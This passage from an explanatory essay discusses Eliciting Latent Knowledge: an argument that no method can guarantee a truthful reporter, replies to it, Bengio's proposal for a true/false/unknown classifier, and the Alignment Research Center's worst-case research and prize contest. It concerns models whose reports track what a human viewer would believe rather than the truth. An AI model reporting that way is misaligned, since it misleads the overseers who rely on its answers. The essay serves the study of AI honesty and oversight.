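One argument holds that no method could offer the guarantee that people want. Suppose a method takes a set of easy cases with correct labels and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't have labelled. We could add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. The new reporter would extend the set further, and repeating the process would eventually settle every case from a modest list of easy answers.

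That looks absurd because some cases depend on things that are absent from the easy ones. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer digest ordinary food. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. The examples of healthy dogs and safe diamonds include no mirrored ones, so the method would apparently need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to treat the two cases differently. The conclusion is that at least one of the two properties must be unattainable.

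Critics have replied that repeating the method can't create information, so it can settle the hard cases only if the easy ones already contain the answer, and then a single careful inference could do it. They also note that real guarantees would be imperfect. If each round had a 99 percent chance of adding no error, a hundred rounds would have only a 37 percent chance of avoiding error altogether. And even if every round covered a little more, the rounds might never reach every case.

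The most important reply is that a reporter may refuse to answer. Narrow elicitation leaves out cases where the question has become unclear, but it still covers many where the answer is clear and people can't see it, such as a picture in front of the camera. A reporter could extend its answers to those cases and stop there. The defender of the argument can respond that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people care about, as the dog shows. That is a fair point, and it suggests that even a narrow reporter has to learn something about human purposes from its easy examples. But the argument is still not a proof, as its defenders concede.

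Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts a more modest guarantee. He proposes training an AI on data that separates claims known to be true from reports that somebody made a claim. The AI would then classify statements as true, false or unknown. It might withhold things it knows, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be right, and people could refuse any plan it didn't confidently call safe. Bengio says this doesn't fully solve ELK. When asked which part of his proposal might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the AI's variables would drift, and suggested testing whether they still matched those of an ordinary language model. That test would miss any drift the ordinary model shared.

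### Whether the worst case has a solution

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected methods that could fail on hypothetical predictors that may not resemble any real network. The failures in their report therefore don't show that reporters will usually fail in practice. People who are optimistic about what will happen in practice mostly expect either that simple training will work, or that AI systems weak enough to supervise will help solve the problem before it becomes urgent.

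In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues were fairly hopeful. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution that works in the worst case is possible, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. They couldn't say whether matching up two ontologies was half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth. The contest that followed brought no solution. Prizes went to proposals that survived every counterexample published by then, and the judges responded with new counterexamples.

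The Alignment Research Center doesn't seem to have published newer odds. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the center's current work as a systematic, theoretically grounded approach to explaining neural networks' behavior mechanically. This is close to the earlier idea of explaining why a reporter is consistent. A good enough explanation of a network might show whether a reporter's answer depends on the diamond or on what a viewer would believe. But nobody has produced a method that does this for every predictor, or proved that none exists.
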